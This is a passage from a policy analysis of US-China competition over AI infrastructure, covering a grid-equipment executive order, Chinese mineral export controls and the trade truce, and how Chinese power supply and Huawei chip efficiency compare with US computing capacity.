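Trump's earlier order, Executive Order 13920 of May 1, 2020, banned similar transactions involving "foreign adversaries", but it did not cover inverters, battery storage or uninterruptible power supplies, and it gave the energy secretary no direct power over installed equipment. The Energy Department was supposed to write rules within 150 days. In October 2020, after the deadline had passed, an official told POWER magazine that a proposal would come "later this fall".

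The department's main action under that order came in December 2020, when it prohibited certain Chinese equipment for utilities that directly served critical defense sites. On taking office, President Biden suspended the 2020 order for 90 days, and he never reinstated it.

Even so, utilities largely stopped buying from Chinese suppliers. Martin describes lenders and investors who made developers promise to pay for any future replacement of banned equipment, and he finds those terms still in many financing documents. The uncertainty had much of the effect of a ban, while the department was telling companies that "no equipment is prohibited".

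This time the deadline is December 24, 2026. The department asked for public comments in September, and its questions suggest it does not know what is already on the grid. According to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), it asked owners what records they keep of each device's manufacturer, firmware and remote connections, and which details are usually missing. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that in early November industry groups were still urging officials to restrict equipment by what it can do instead of where it comes from. Pillsbury expects the department to need the full 120 days, and the 2020 experience suggests it could need longer.

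### Whether the order covers a data center

The equipment list includes transformers, generators, batteries and uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), all of which data centers use. But it covers only items used in "bulk-power system substations, control rooms, or power generating stations", so lawyers can argue either way about whether it covers the equipment in nearly every part of a data center site.

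| Data center equipment | Reason to think the order covers it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Site substation and large transformer | It takes power from lines above 69 kilovolts, and the list includes substation transformers | It serves one customer, so the transmission network could run without it |
| UPS | The list includes UPSs "supporting critical infrastructure" | It sits in a computer building, not a grid substation or power plant |
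| Backup generators | The list includes them by name | Same as for the UPS |
| Large battery beside the site | The list includes battery storage, and the battery may supply the grid | A battery that never sends power out has a weaker link to the grid |
| On-site gas plant | It is a generating station | The grid may not need it for reliability |
| Medium transformers | They are part of the same electrical system | They work well below 69 kilovolts and only distribute power within the site |

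Boucher initially reads the order as applying only as far as the substation transformer, which seems the most natural reading of the text, but he adds that the wording appears to target Chinese equipment for AI. Pillsbury cautions that equipment is not exempt just because it is on the customer's side of the meter, particularly if it connects at transmission voltage or supports critical infrastructure.

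Coverage is hardest to determine for uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs). If "critical infrastructure" includes data centers, the phrase could cover thousands of UPSs, but the limit at the start of the list would confine it to those in places like utility control rooms. Security is a reason to include data centers. In July 2024, a fault on a line in Northern Virginia caused data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand within moments, according to NERC. Someone who could command many UPSs at once could deliberately cause a similar drop in demand. Backup generators matter less because American and European companies such as Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce are leading suppliers.

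The order could delay a data center even if it covers nothing on the site. A new campus often needs upgrades to the utility's transmission network, and those upgrades may well fall under the order, as Phillips, Connors and colleagues (2026) explain in *Executive Order Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System*. If the utility has to change suppliers, the data center has to wait for the upgrades.

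### What the restrictions could cost

Wood Mackenzie says the order could affect a market of "more than $22 billion in imports since 2025". This is the value of goods, almost all Chinese, imported over roughly 20 months, or about $13 billion a year. It is not an estimate of the ban's cost, and the firm's public summary does not break it down by type of equipment.

Transformers can account for only a small part. Chinese customs data imply sales of all types of transformer to the United States of about $1.7 billion over the same period, or 8 percent of the total. Batteries probably account for much of the rest, and Boucher calls them "far and away the biggest concern".

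The cost to buyers depends on how much more they pay elsewhere and how long they wait. If they replaced the full $13 billion a year at prices 20 to 50 percent higher, they would pay an extra $2.6 billion to $6.5 billion annually. The upper figure is about a fifth of the cost of Stargate Abilene. The cost would be lower if the department exempted a lot of equipment, and higher if buyers could not find replacements.

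Delays could be much more expensive for an individual project. Under the earlier assumptions, financing the idle buildings and chips served by one 100 MVA transformer costs about $22 million a month. A developer who lost a Chinese transformer shortly before delivery and waited another year for a replacement would pay about $260 million, more than 60 times the transformer's assumed $4 million price. A ban that overrides signed contracts would leave developers little time to limit such losses.

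This would mostly affect data centers, since few utilities still buy Chinese equipment. Boucher says Chinese imports of large power transformers have quadrupled since 2023, as data center demand has grown. The order could therefore slow the AI construction that Trump cited as a reason for protecting the grid.

Chinese manufacturers expect little harm from the order. Sieyuan Electric told China Daily that overseas sales make up less than 30 percent of its revenue and come from more than 100 countries and regions. TBEA and Mingyang Electric reported no material disruption. Companies have reason to reassure investors, but these statements are consistent with the modest share of China's exports that goes to the United States. Jinpan Technology's confidence is less secure. It argues that its North American products fall outside the order because they serve the customer's side of the network, but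 the Energy Department has yet to settle that question.

Suppose a successful attack on the grid would cause $250 billion in damage. A broad ban costing $5 billion a year would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of such an attack by 2 percentage points. A ban limited to control equipment, at perhaps $500 million a year, would need a reduction of only 0.2 points. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well. But extending the ban from controllers to cores and cells adds most of the cost and does almost nothing to prevent remote sabotage, so the benefit of encouraging new factories would have to justify the extra cost.

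The narrow approach is harder to enforce because inspectors would have to re-examine firmware after each update, whereas they can easily check where a factory is. Krejsa and Benich suggest isolating foreign components behind trusted controls and limited network access, then testing whether the isolation works. A large cloud company could probably manage that better than a small rural utility.

### Inverters and optical transceivers

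On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) added all foreign-made power inverters to its Covered List of security threats, whatever the manufacturer's nationality. The FCC must authorize many electronic devices before companies can sell them, and it cannot authorize new models of listed equipment unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security approves an exception.

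Three weeks later, the FCC (2026) issued a second notice that narrowed the entry to inverters that work in parallel with the utility grid and can accept a remote connection, wired or wireless. The Department of War had concluded that inverters without a grid connection can cause only local problems. An ordinary UPS never sends power back to the utility, so it probably falls outside the listing, but a battery that supplies the grid would need a compliant inverter.

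The revised listing selects equipment partly by function, as Krejsa and Benich recommend, but it treats German inverters the same as Chinese ones. Industrial policy seems to explain this better than security does. The list excludes inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit or are made in the United States with more than 65 percent domestic components by cost. Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026), written before the revision, also found that the exemption process depended on a commitment to American manufacturing rather than on the product's security. US-headquartered firms start from a small base, having accounted for only 7 percent of the country's inverter shipments in 2020.

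In early August, Hendel and Desrochers (2026) reported in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese optical transceivers, citing three industry officials. By September 15, the transceivers had avoided the FCC's restrictions, according to Lee and Cheng (2026) in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*. Martin wrote in late August that the administration was weighing a wider ban on Chinese data center equipment, so it could consider restricting transceivers again.

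Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* that Chinese companies make two-thirds of the world's transceivers. If American data centers needed half of all transceivers, they could buy every module made by other countries' companies and still be a third short of what they need. Li (2026) warns in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* that a ban could leave AI chips idle until Western suppliers expand. The modules contain firmware, so a hidden command could in principle disable them, but they usually depend on the network switch that houses them for contact with the outside. Securing the switch would address much of that risk without giving up the Chinese supply.

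## China's own export controls, and which side a cutoff would hurt more

China can also refuse to sell. Since 2023 it has built an export licensing system much like the American one, mostly for minerals and know-how. In October 2025 it also claimed authority over some goods that foreign companies make outside China.

### How the controls grew

China began with gallium and germanium, which refiners recover as by-products of aluminum and zinc. From August 2023, exporters needed a license from the Ministry of Commerce to sell either metal abroad. The ministry added antimony in 2024. That December, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the ministry banned sales of all three to the United States. Banned materials still reached the United States, much as restricted American chips still reach China. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported over 3,800 tons of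 antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in five months, about as much as in the previous three years combined.

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's commerce ministry began requiring licenses to export seven of the 17 rare earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets strong at high temperatures. China made 94 percent of the world's permanent magnets in 2024, according to the Climate Leadership Council.

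The April rule allows exports under license, but the ministry may take 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide on an application. A factory with four weeks of magnets in stock could therefore stand idle for five weeks even if the license is approved. Chinese customs recorded 46 tons of magnet exports to the United States in May 2025, 93 percent less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan. In June, after American and Chinese negotiators met in London, shipments to the United States recovered to 353 tons.

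In July 2025 China began requiring licenses to transfer certain methods of making battery cathode materials, including better grades of lithium iron phosphate (LFP). A Chinese company now needs permission to take those methods to a plant in Michigan, whether it sells them or invests in the plant itself, but it can still sell finished cells there. Similarly, the United States licenses sales of H200 chips to China but blocks exports of the machines that would let China make its own.

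The October 2025 rules went furthest, adding five more rare earths, battery materials, industrial diamonds and processing equipment. They also covered products made overseas with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States has long used this kind of control on semiconductors. From December 1, a company outside China would have needed a Chinese license to sell a product abroad if the listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1 percent of its value, or $200,000 for a $200 million lithography machine.

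China would have struggled to check compliance with its October rule, since its inspectors cannot take apart machines in Dutch factories. But like the American foreign direct product rule, the October rule relied on what suppliers stood to lose. A Japanese magnet maker that ignored it would have risked losing its supply of Chinese dysprosium.

### Where the materials go

| Material | Some uses in chips and power equipment | Chinese control in December 2026 |
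|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Transistors in server power supplies, lasers in optical transceivers | License; ban on US sales paused |
| Germanium | Core of optical fiber, some high-speed chips | License; ban on US sales paused |
| Antimony | Flame retardants in circuit boards and cables | License; ban on US sales paused |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Magnets in the motors of chipmaking machines and pumps | License |
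| Yttrium | Protective coatings in etching machines and on gas turbine blades | License |
| Erbium | Amplifiers for long fiber links | Paused |
| LFP cathodes | Grid batteries | License for the know-how; control on the material paused |

Large transformers hardly appear in this table because they consist mainly of steel, copper, paper and oil. A mineral cutoff would do more damage to chip factories, and a yttrium shortage could also affect the gas turbines that some data centers use to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

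American chipmakers get just over 5 percent of their equipment and materials from China, but about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires (Ruberry 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*). The low overall share hides how much essential inputs matter. American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) makes the same point about specialty gases and chemicals, a $5 billion business that supports a $1 trillion chip industry, so losing inputs worth half a percent of the industry's value could stop much of the rest of it.

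The worst case is a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that this would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of GDP. Companies can also stockpile enough to last a long time, because the quantities are small. The world produces less than 1,000 tons of new gallium a year. The American Enterprise Institute recommends building reserves and having chipmakers test second suppliers in advance. It considers full self-sufficiency unrealistic.

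Chinese supplies of circuit boards, as well as minerals, are at risk, according to USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a chapter by the commission that advises Congress on China. The commission expects older types of chips to become a risk too if Chinese factories drive their competitors out of business.

### The truce and its two-month extension

The October rules came just over a week after a major American rule, the "affiliates rule" of September 30, 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods. A listed company could often avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. The affiliates rule extended them to any company in which listed companies together own at least 50 percent, as BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) explains. For example, if one listed company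 owns 30 percent of a chip designer and another owns 20 percent, the rule covers the designer.

Trump responded to the October rules by threatening an extra 100 percent tariff. He and Xi Jinping then met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a truce. China paused the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026. BIS expected the suspension to spare exporters 245 license applications. That number is not a reliable measure of how many Chinese subsidiaries benefited, because suppliers who expect a refusal often don't apply.

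When the year ended, both governments extended their pauses by two months. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which BIS filed on November 5, keeps the affiliates rule on hold until January 10, 2027. On November 9, China announced that its pause on new rare earth controls would run until the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also suspended for two more months its ban on exporting dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to 16 American organizations. The pause on China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States has a separate timetable and now ends on January 27, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions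 suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

The truce never covered the export licenses that China has required for seven rare earths since April 2025. Shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 but announced no agreement on any of this. The Chinese government's account did not mention rare earths, chip controls or the truce. It promised only an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase from May. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) found no tariff changes, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved. Observers expect a further extension when the two leaders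 meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Without one, the affiliates rule returns automatically.

### Could China withhold transformers or batteries?

None of the Chinese controls described above covers finished transformers, but some cover batteries. The July 2025 limits on battery know-how remain in force, and the paused October rules would require licenses for LFP cathode material and for cells that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram. The LFP cells in most grid batteries store less than 200, so American utilities could still buy them from China without those licenses, while cell factories in America and South Korea would be at risk. The October rules look designed more to keep battery manufacturing in China than to deprive Americans of batteries.

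Beijing could easily stop a 400-ton transformer at a port, but large transformers don't qualify as a chokepoint because other countries supply nearly all of the ones the United States imports. Those suppliers' factories are full, though, so a cutoff would hurt the United States by delaying deliveries.

Delay would hurt the buyer far more than the seller. By the earlier estimate, a developer who lost a Chinese transformer shortly before delivery could pay about $260 million while waiting another year. The manufacturer would lose a $4 million order, or less if it found another customer.

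The estimate of the developer's loss assumes that the site is otherwise ready and that nobody can borrow a transformer or send the chips elsewhere. The true gap would therefore be narrower, though it would still favor China.

The threat is weaker than these figures suggest. Trump's August 2026 order already lets the energy secretary block many of these purchases, and China gains little by threatening to withhold equipment that the US government may soon refuse. The order probably doesn't cover the medium transformers inside a data center, but those are easier to replace.

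The other reason is that Americans bought only 12 percent of China's transformer exports in the first ten months of 2026. A cutoff would show the buyers of the other 88 percent that their orders might also depend on politics. Chinese manufacturers have been winning customers from Korean and European rivals partly by delivering sooner, and a reputation for canceling orders would reverse some of those gains.

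The Climate Leadership Council raises the risk that China could also apply the method of its October rules to transformer parts. Mexico sends about 95 percent of its transformer exports to the United States. If Beijing offered a Mexican factory Chinese materials only on condition that it stopped selling to Americans, the factory would lose nearly all its export market by agreeing, so it would probably look for other materials. The tactic would work only for parts that nobody else could supply in time.

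### Epoch AI's estimate of who is more exposed

In October 2026 Daniel Carey estimated for Epoch AI that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. He traced chips through input-output tables and modeled both a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling.

An input-output table shows how much each industry buys from every other industry, at home and abroad, for each dollar of its own output. Suppose a carmaker spends 1 cent of every dollar of sales on chips and 10 cents on electronic modules, whose makers in turn spend 30 cents of every dollar on chips. Then:

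chip content = 1 + (10 × 0.30) = 4 cents per dollar

A count of the carmaker's own chip purchases would find only a quarter of this. For a whole economy, analysts put the purchases in a matrix, A, and add up every round of suppliers:

total requirements = I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, representing the final product itself. To model a Taiwan shock with an input-output table, an analyst removes some or all of Taiwan's chip output and follows the loss through every industry that uses chips directly or indirectly. *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) used input-output data to study American dependence on foreign suppliers in general, and found that dependence on China was much greater than ordinary trade statistics suggest.

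China's higher exposure is plausible. The country imported about $385 billion of chips in 2024, many of them for phones and computers that its factories assemble for the rest of the world. The American economy relies more on services, so it uses fewer chips per dollar of output.

But input-output tables measure dependence by value, and a shortage of cheap parts can stop the production of expensive goods. In 2021 carmakers failed to build millions of cars because they could not get chips that often cost a few dollars. The tables also record past purchases, not stockpiles or how quickly a buyer could switch suppliers. And a measure of exposure to semiconductor shocks leaves out Chinese magnets, minerals and batteries. The 2.7 is a reasonable estimate of which economy needs foreign chips more, but not of who would win an exchange of cutoffs in which each side withholds what it controls.

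### Taiwan

Both countries depend on Taiwan, and other estimates also suggest that China's economy as a whole has more to lose. Insurance Journal (2026) published estimates that a war over Taiwan would reduce GDP by 11 percent in China and 6.6 percent in the United States in the first year, a ratio of about 1.7. South Korea would lose 23 percent and Japan 14.7 percent, so some of the heaviest losses would fall on American allies.

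For AI the order is probably reversed. American chip designers rely on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and even dies from its Arizona plant have often gone to Taiwan for packaging. If the Taiwanese factories stopped, Nvidia would lose most of its output, while Huawei could in principle keep making chips with dies from SMIC on the mainland. A war would presumably also cut SMIC off from foreign parts and servicing, so Huawei's output might not last.

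After a cutoff, the United States would still have its existing chips. According to Epoch AI, 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. That sevenfold lead would shrink slowly, but American companies that planned on several times more computing power each year would have to stop expanding.

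RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that dependence on Taiwan's chips may give China an asymmetric advantage, and that the United States would generally have no good options if unification cut off the supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* proposes using American dependence to make a business case for Taiwan's stability, including in Beijing. The chip controls make that case somewhat harder to make, because every order that moves from TSMC to SMIC reduces what Chinese AI companies would lose in a war. The rest of China's economy would still suffer badly.

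### What the mineral controls won

China's mineral controls have won American concessions even though China is more exposed to chip shocks. The clearest example is the affiliates rule, a security control rather than a tariff, which BIS suspended within six weeks of publishing it, on nearly the same dates as China's pause.

An earlier case supports the same conclusion. In May 2025, during the magnet shortage, the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after the London talks had restored some magnet shipments. The administration then let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked that decision to the agreement on magnets. The H20 decision is weaker evidence, because Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales and Lutnick had reason to present them as part of a good deal.

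China could win concessions despite having more to lose partly because its controls did damage sooner. The magnet controls closed car plants within about two months, while Huawei's stockpile of memory delayed the worst effects of the American controls by roughly two years. An elected government under pressure from carmakers will often concede more to end a small immediate loss than its opponent will concede to avoid a large one later.

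China's leverage has limits, though. Its mineral controls did not stop the American rule on renting chips abroad, the biggest tightening of US chip policy in Trump's second term, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China has vowed to retaliate against such curbs, but five days after the rule took effect, news came that it had extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban. It may have agreed to the extension beforehand, or it may be saving the ban for a more important dispute.

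China's leverage will also decline as other countries build their own supply. In July 2025 the US government agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company's large new magnet plant is due in 2028. A mine or magnet plant takes years to build, but China will probably need much longer to produce commercial EUV machines. China could respond by restricting other materials or know-how. In early November 2026 it proposed export curbs on AI, biopharmaceutical and solar technology, according to China Briefing.

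### Should security controls be part of a trade deal?

Supporters of bargaining can point out that the United States needs magnets now and that China wants advanced technology more than most other American goods. If the United States refused to discuss export controls, it would have mainly tariffs to bargain with, and American consumers pay for those too.

Opponents object, with good reason, that China can issue magnet licenses one shipment at a time and stop whenever it likes, whereas an H200 that reaches Shenzhen will work there for years. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted by AsiaOne, says that China has learned not to fulfill its side of a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step." Under the truce, the United States suspended the whole affiliates rule, yet rare-earth shipments have not returned to normal.

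Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group goes further and says the United States has strategically "gained nothing" from its dealings with Xi. That seems too harsh, because the October rules could have disrupted chip factories worldwide and they have never taken effect. But Washington made concessions to keep China from carrying out a threat it made only after the affiliates rule, and that gives China a reason to make more threats.

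Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes the American approaches of denial and bargaining for treating chips as a lasting chokepoint. It argues that smuggling and more efficient software will weaken any control on hardware, and it recommends adding limits on cloud access and on the use of trained models. The efficiency argument is doubtful, since companies with more chips can use the same methods. The paper's complaint about unpredictability is stronger, because the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan have to decide whether to bear the cost of matching American controls, and they have less reason to do so if Washington might trade those controls away the next month.

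How much the United States would give up in a bargain depends on what China can make for itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares strict enforcement and no H200 sales with a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. It measures computing power installed in the United States as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent.

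| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows strongly | 2030, if it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the 2030 gap less than twice as wide as a deal would if Chinese production grows strongly, but more than three times as wide if it grows weakly. Chip sales and rentals are therefore most valuable as concessions when China cannot make enough chips itself, which is also when the United States has the most to lose by offering them. The controls on lithography and memory affect how much Chinese production grows, so trading them away would be a bigger concession than licensing a batch of chips.

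Rhodium Group expects the United States to adopt neither policy in full, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House. A reasonable compromise would be to bargain with concessions that Washington can quickly reverse, such as lower tariffs or rental access to chips for running models, and leave chipmaking machines out of trade talks. Suspending the affiliates rule falls in between, because BIS can restore the rule in a day but cannot recover what the subsidiaries bought during the suspension.

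## Whether abundant electricity makes up for weaker chips

The American chip controls would matter less if China could compensate for weak chips by running more of them. That takes a lot of electricity, which China has. China Daily (2026), a state newspaper, calls the country's power supply a "strategic counterweight" to the controls. According to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026), American executives have made much the same argument. OpenAI warned that the United States cannot keep its AI lead if the "electron gap" persists, and Elon Musk predicted that China would "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. Both would gain from faster permits for the data centers they plan to build, though they may still be right.

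An inefficient chip is a serious handicap for a company that has to ration power, but only a minor expense when power is abundant. If Chinese companies can plug in every Huawei Ascend chip as it arrives, while American companies leave Nvidia chips unused because they lack a grid connection, then China is closer to the United States in working computing power than in chip production.

### How fast each grid is growing

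Yew and Wen report that China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025 and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, more than the European Union's total. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* gives the two countries' additions for 2025. The data center forecasts below for China come from The Daily Star, and those for the United States come from Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* and Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*.

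| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10,600 TWh | About 4,400 TWh |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 434 GW (wind and solar only) | 53 GW (large-scale generation and storage) |
| Data center demand around 2030 | 479 TWh | 383 to 793 TWh |
| Data centers' share of electricity around 2030 | 3 to 4 percent | About 9 percent |

The capacity figures exaggerate the difference, because wind and solar farms produce much less than their rated capacity on average. If China's produce 16 percent, the 434 gigawatts of capacity will supply an average of about 70 gigawatts, or 610 terawatt-hours a year. Other customers will use most of that. David Fishman, who studies Chinese electricity, told Fortune (2025) that China's annual demand grows each year by more than Germany's entire consumption, which is roughly 500 terawatt-hours. Still, a grid growing that fast can supply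 some data centers.

A new data center in Northern Virginia may wait up to seven years for power, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. The median new American power plant needed 55 months to get a grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005, Works in Progress reports.

One example in China is Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where the first AI building was running 20 months after workers started clearing the land, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The grid connection evidently didn't delay construction for long.

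### Chips or power, whichever runs out first

A data center needs both chips and electricity, so:

usable computing power = the smaller of (what the chips can do) and (what the power supply can run)

A country with 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of chips and enough power for 5 million has 1 million. Doubling its power adds nothing.

Where power is scarce, efficiency determines how much computing each gigawatt supports. Three comparisons of the Ascend 910C with Nvidia's Blackwell chips give similar results. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) provides the chip ratings, and *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares the linked systems. The last row divides the power of the computing equipment by H100e, using Epoch AI's Horinger estimates, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Colossus 2*.

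| What is compared | Huawei | Nvidia | Power Huawei needs for the same computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 910C: 752 at 700 W | B200: 2,250 at 1,000 W | 2.1 times |
| A linked system | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | 2.5 times |
| A data center | Horinger: 2.1 kW per H100e; Ulanqab: 1.8 kW | Colossus 2: 0.85 kW per H100e | 2.1 to 2.5 times |

The data center row is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI assumes a chip efficiency when it estimates what the Chinese sites contain. But the ratio is still above two when calculated from the ratings alone.

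Huawei needs about 230 chips to match one Nvidia rack of 72. Patel and colleagues argue that China can supply the extra electricity, and that it has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". Abundant power makes such a design practical, but Huawei still has to obtain enough chips to build it.

### How much power Huawei's chips could use

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the CloudMatrix's consumption as 11.4 kilowatts per terabyte of memory. Its 384 chips have 128 gigabytes each, or 49 terabytes in all, so the system draws about 560 kilowatts. That is roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, twice the chip's own rating, because the servers and optical links use power as well. If cooling and electrical losses add 30 percent, each chip needs about 2 kilowatts:

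1.5 million chips × 2 kilowatts = 3 gigawatts

The true figure is probably lower, because half of Huawei's estimated 2026 output is the newer Ascend 950PR, and Lockwood lists a card built on that chip at under 600 watts.

China generates about 1,210 gigawatts on average, and running the chips Huawei makes in a year would use a quarter of one percent of that. Colossus 2 uses roughly 2.2 kilowatts per chip before cooling. At that rate, Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips would need about 17 gigawatts with cooling. Nvidia's customers therefore need almost six times as much power as Huawei's and get 26 times as much computing.

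Chips, rather than electricity, are clearly the limit on AI computing in China. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data center in Inner Mongolia, and TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. That is two-thirds of the 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can build with Chinese memory in 2026. The chips would need about 240 megawatts before cooling, and the site is planned for about a gigawatt. Huawei has also put off selling its AI chips widely abroad because it cannot meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

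Local governments are nonetheless building data centers before there are chips to fill them. Trivium China (2026) calculates that projects already operating account for only 7.5 percent of Inner Mongolia's planned investment in computing, and interprets the rest as a bet that Chinese chip production will grow fast enough to fill the buildings. Earlier bets of this kind often failed. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes how provinces with cheap power competed to attract data centers, overbuilt and left many of them idle. Spare capacity scattered over many small sites is of little use to a developer who needs 100,000 good chips working together.

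### What satellite images of Horinger show

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of the Horinger campus, one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how they estimated its computing power from the outside:

1. They bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around each building. The number, type and size of the units show how much heat they can remove, and nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat.
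2. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because its buildings have too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. That left four buildings, with cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
3. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapor above the towers. They also looked for colored ghosts around the fans, which appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Three of the four buildings were running.
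4. They used Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month delay, to work out which chips would have been available to fill each building.

Epoch AI also assumes that about 76 percent of the rack space is in use, which is the reported rate for the area. That leaves 170 megawatts in the three working buildings. It estimates that they hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents.

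Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Memphis with the most computing power in the world, has about 1.1 million H100e. Horinger has 7 percent of that, or between 3 and 13 percent over the range of the Horinger estimate. The gap has two parts:

gap in computing (14 times) = gap in power (5.6 times) × gap in efficiency (2.5 times)

Horinger is smaller than Colossus 2 as well as less efficient. Even with equally efficient chips, its 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100e, less than a fifth of Colossus 2's total.

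The images cannot show why Huawei hasn't built more there, but a quarter of the rack space is empty, which suggests that the site doesn't lack power or cooling. At least one Chinese site, the Ulanqab campus that ByteDance may be using, is larger, but its 123,000 H100e are only 11 percent of Colossus 2's total.

Newer Ascend chips may not be more efficient. Epoch AI expects another Horinger building to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950DTs, adding 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e. That would be 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, much worse than the present 2.1, because the 950DT has a lower H100e rating than the 910C.

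### When cheap power would start to matter

Suppose Huawei's output grows while its efficiency and its mix of chips stay the same.

| Huawei's yearly output | H100e | Power with cooling | About the same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million chips (2026 estimate) | 0.9 million | 3 GW | 0.25 percent of China's generation |
| 7.5 million (5 times) | 4.4 million | 15 GW | What Nvidia's 2026 chips need |
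| 39 million (26 times) | 23 million | 78 GW | The average output of all the wind and solar China added in 2025 |

Cheap power would start to matter if Huawei's output grew to about five times its present level. Chinese companies would then need as much new electricity each year as Nvidia's customers worldwide do now, and China's faster-growing grid would give them an advantage. To match Nvidia's 2026 output, they would need 26 times as many chips and so much power that the United States would struggle to supply it.

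Epoch AI estimates that Huawei won't reach five times its present output by 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 has 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, which would need 40 to 60 gigawatts at today's efficiency. Abundant electricity could therefore make up for weaker chips in the early 2030s, even though it doesn't in 2026.

The Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with its own forecast that Huawei will make 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year, since 25 times that amount would already be half of Nvidia's.

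Low electricity prices help less than abundant supply does. Trivium China (2025) reports that Chinese subsidies have cut the power bills of some large data centers by up to half, after companies complained about the cost of running inefficient domestic chips. At Horinger's efficiency, one H100e uses about 24 megawatt-hours a year with cooling. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the price in some Chinese regions in 2025, halving the bill saves about $670 a year. At the chip prices assumed earlier, $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, an H100e of computing costs $40,000 from Huawei and $16,000 from Nvidia. The subsidy would take more than 30 years to cover the difference.

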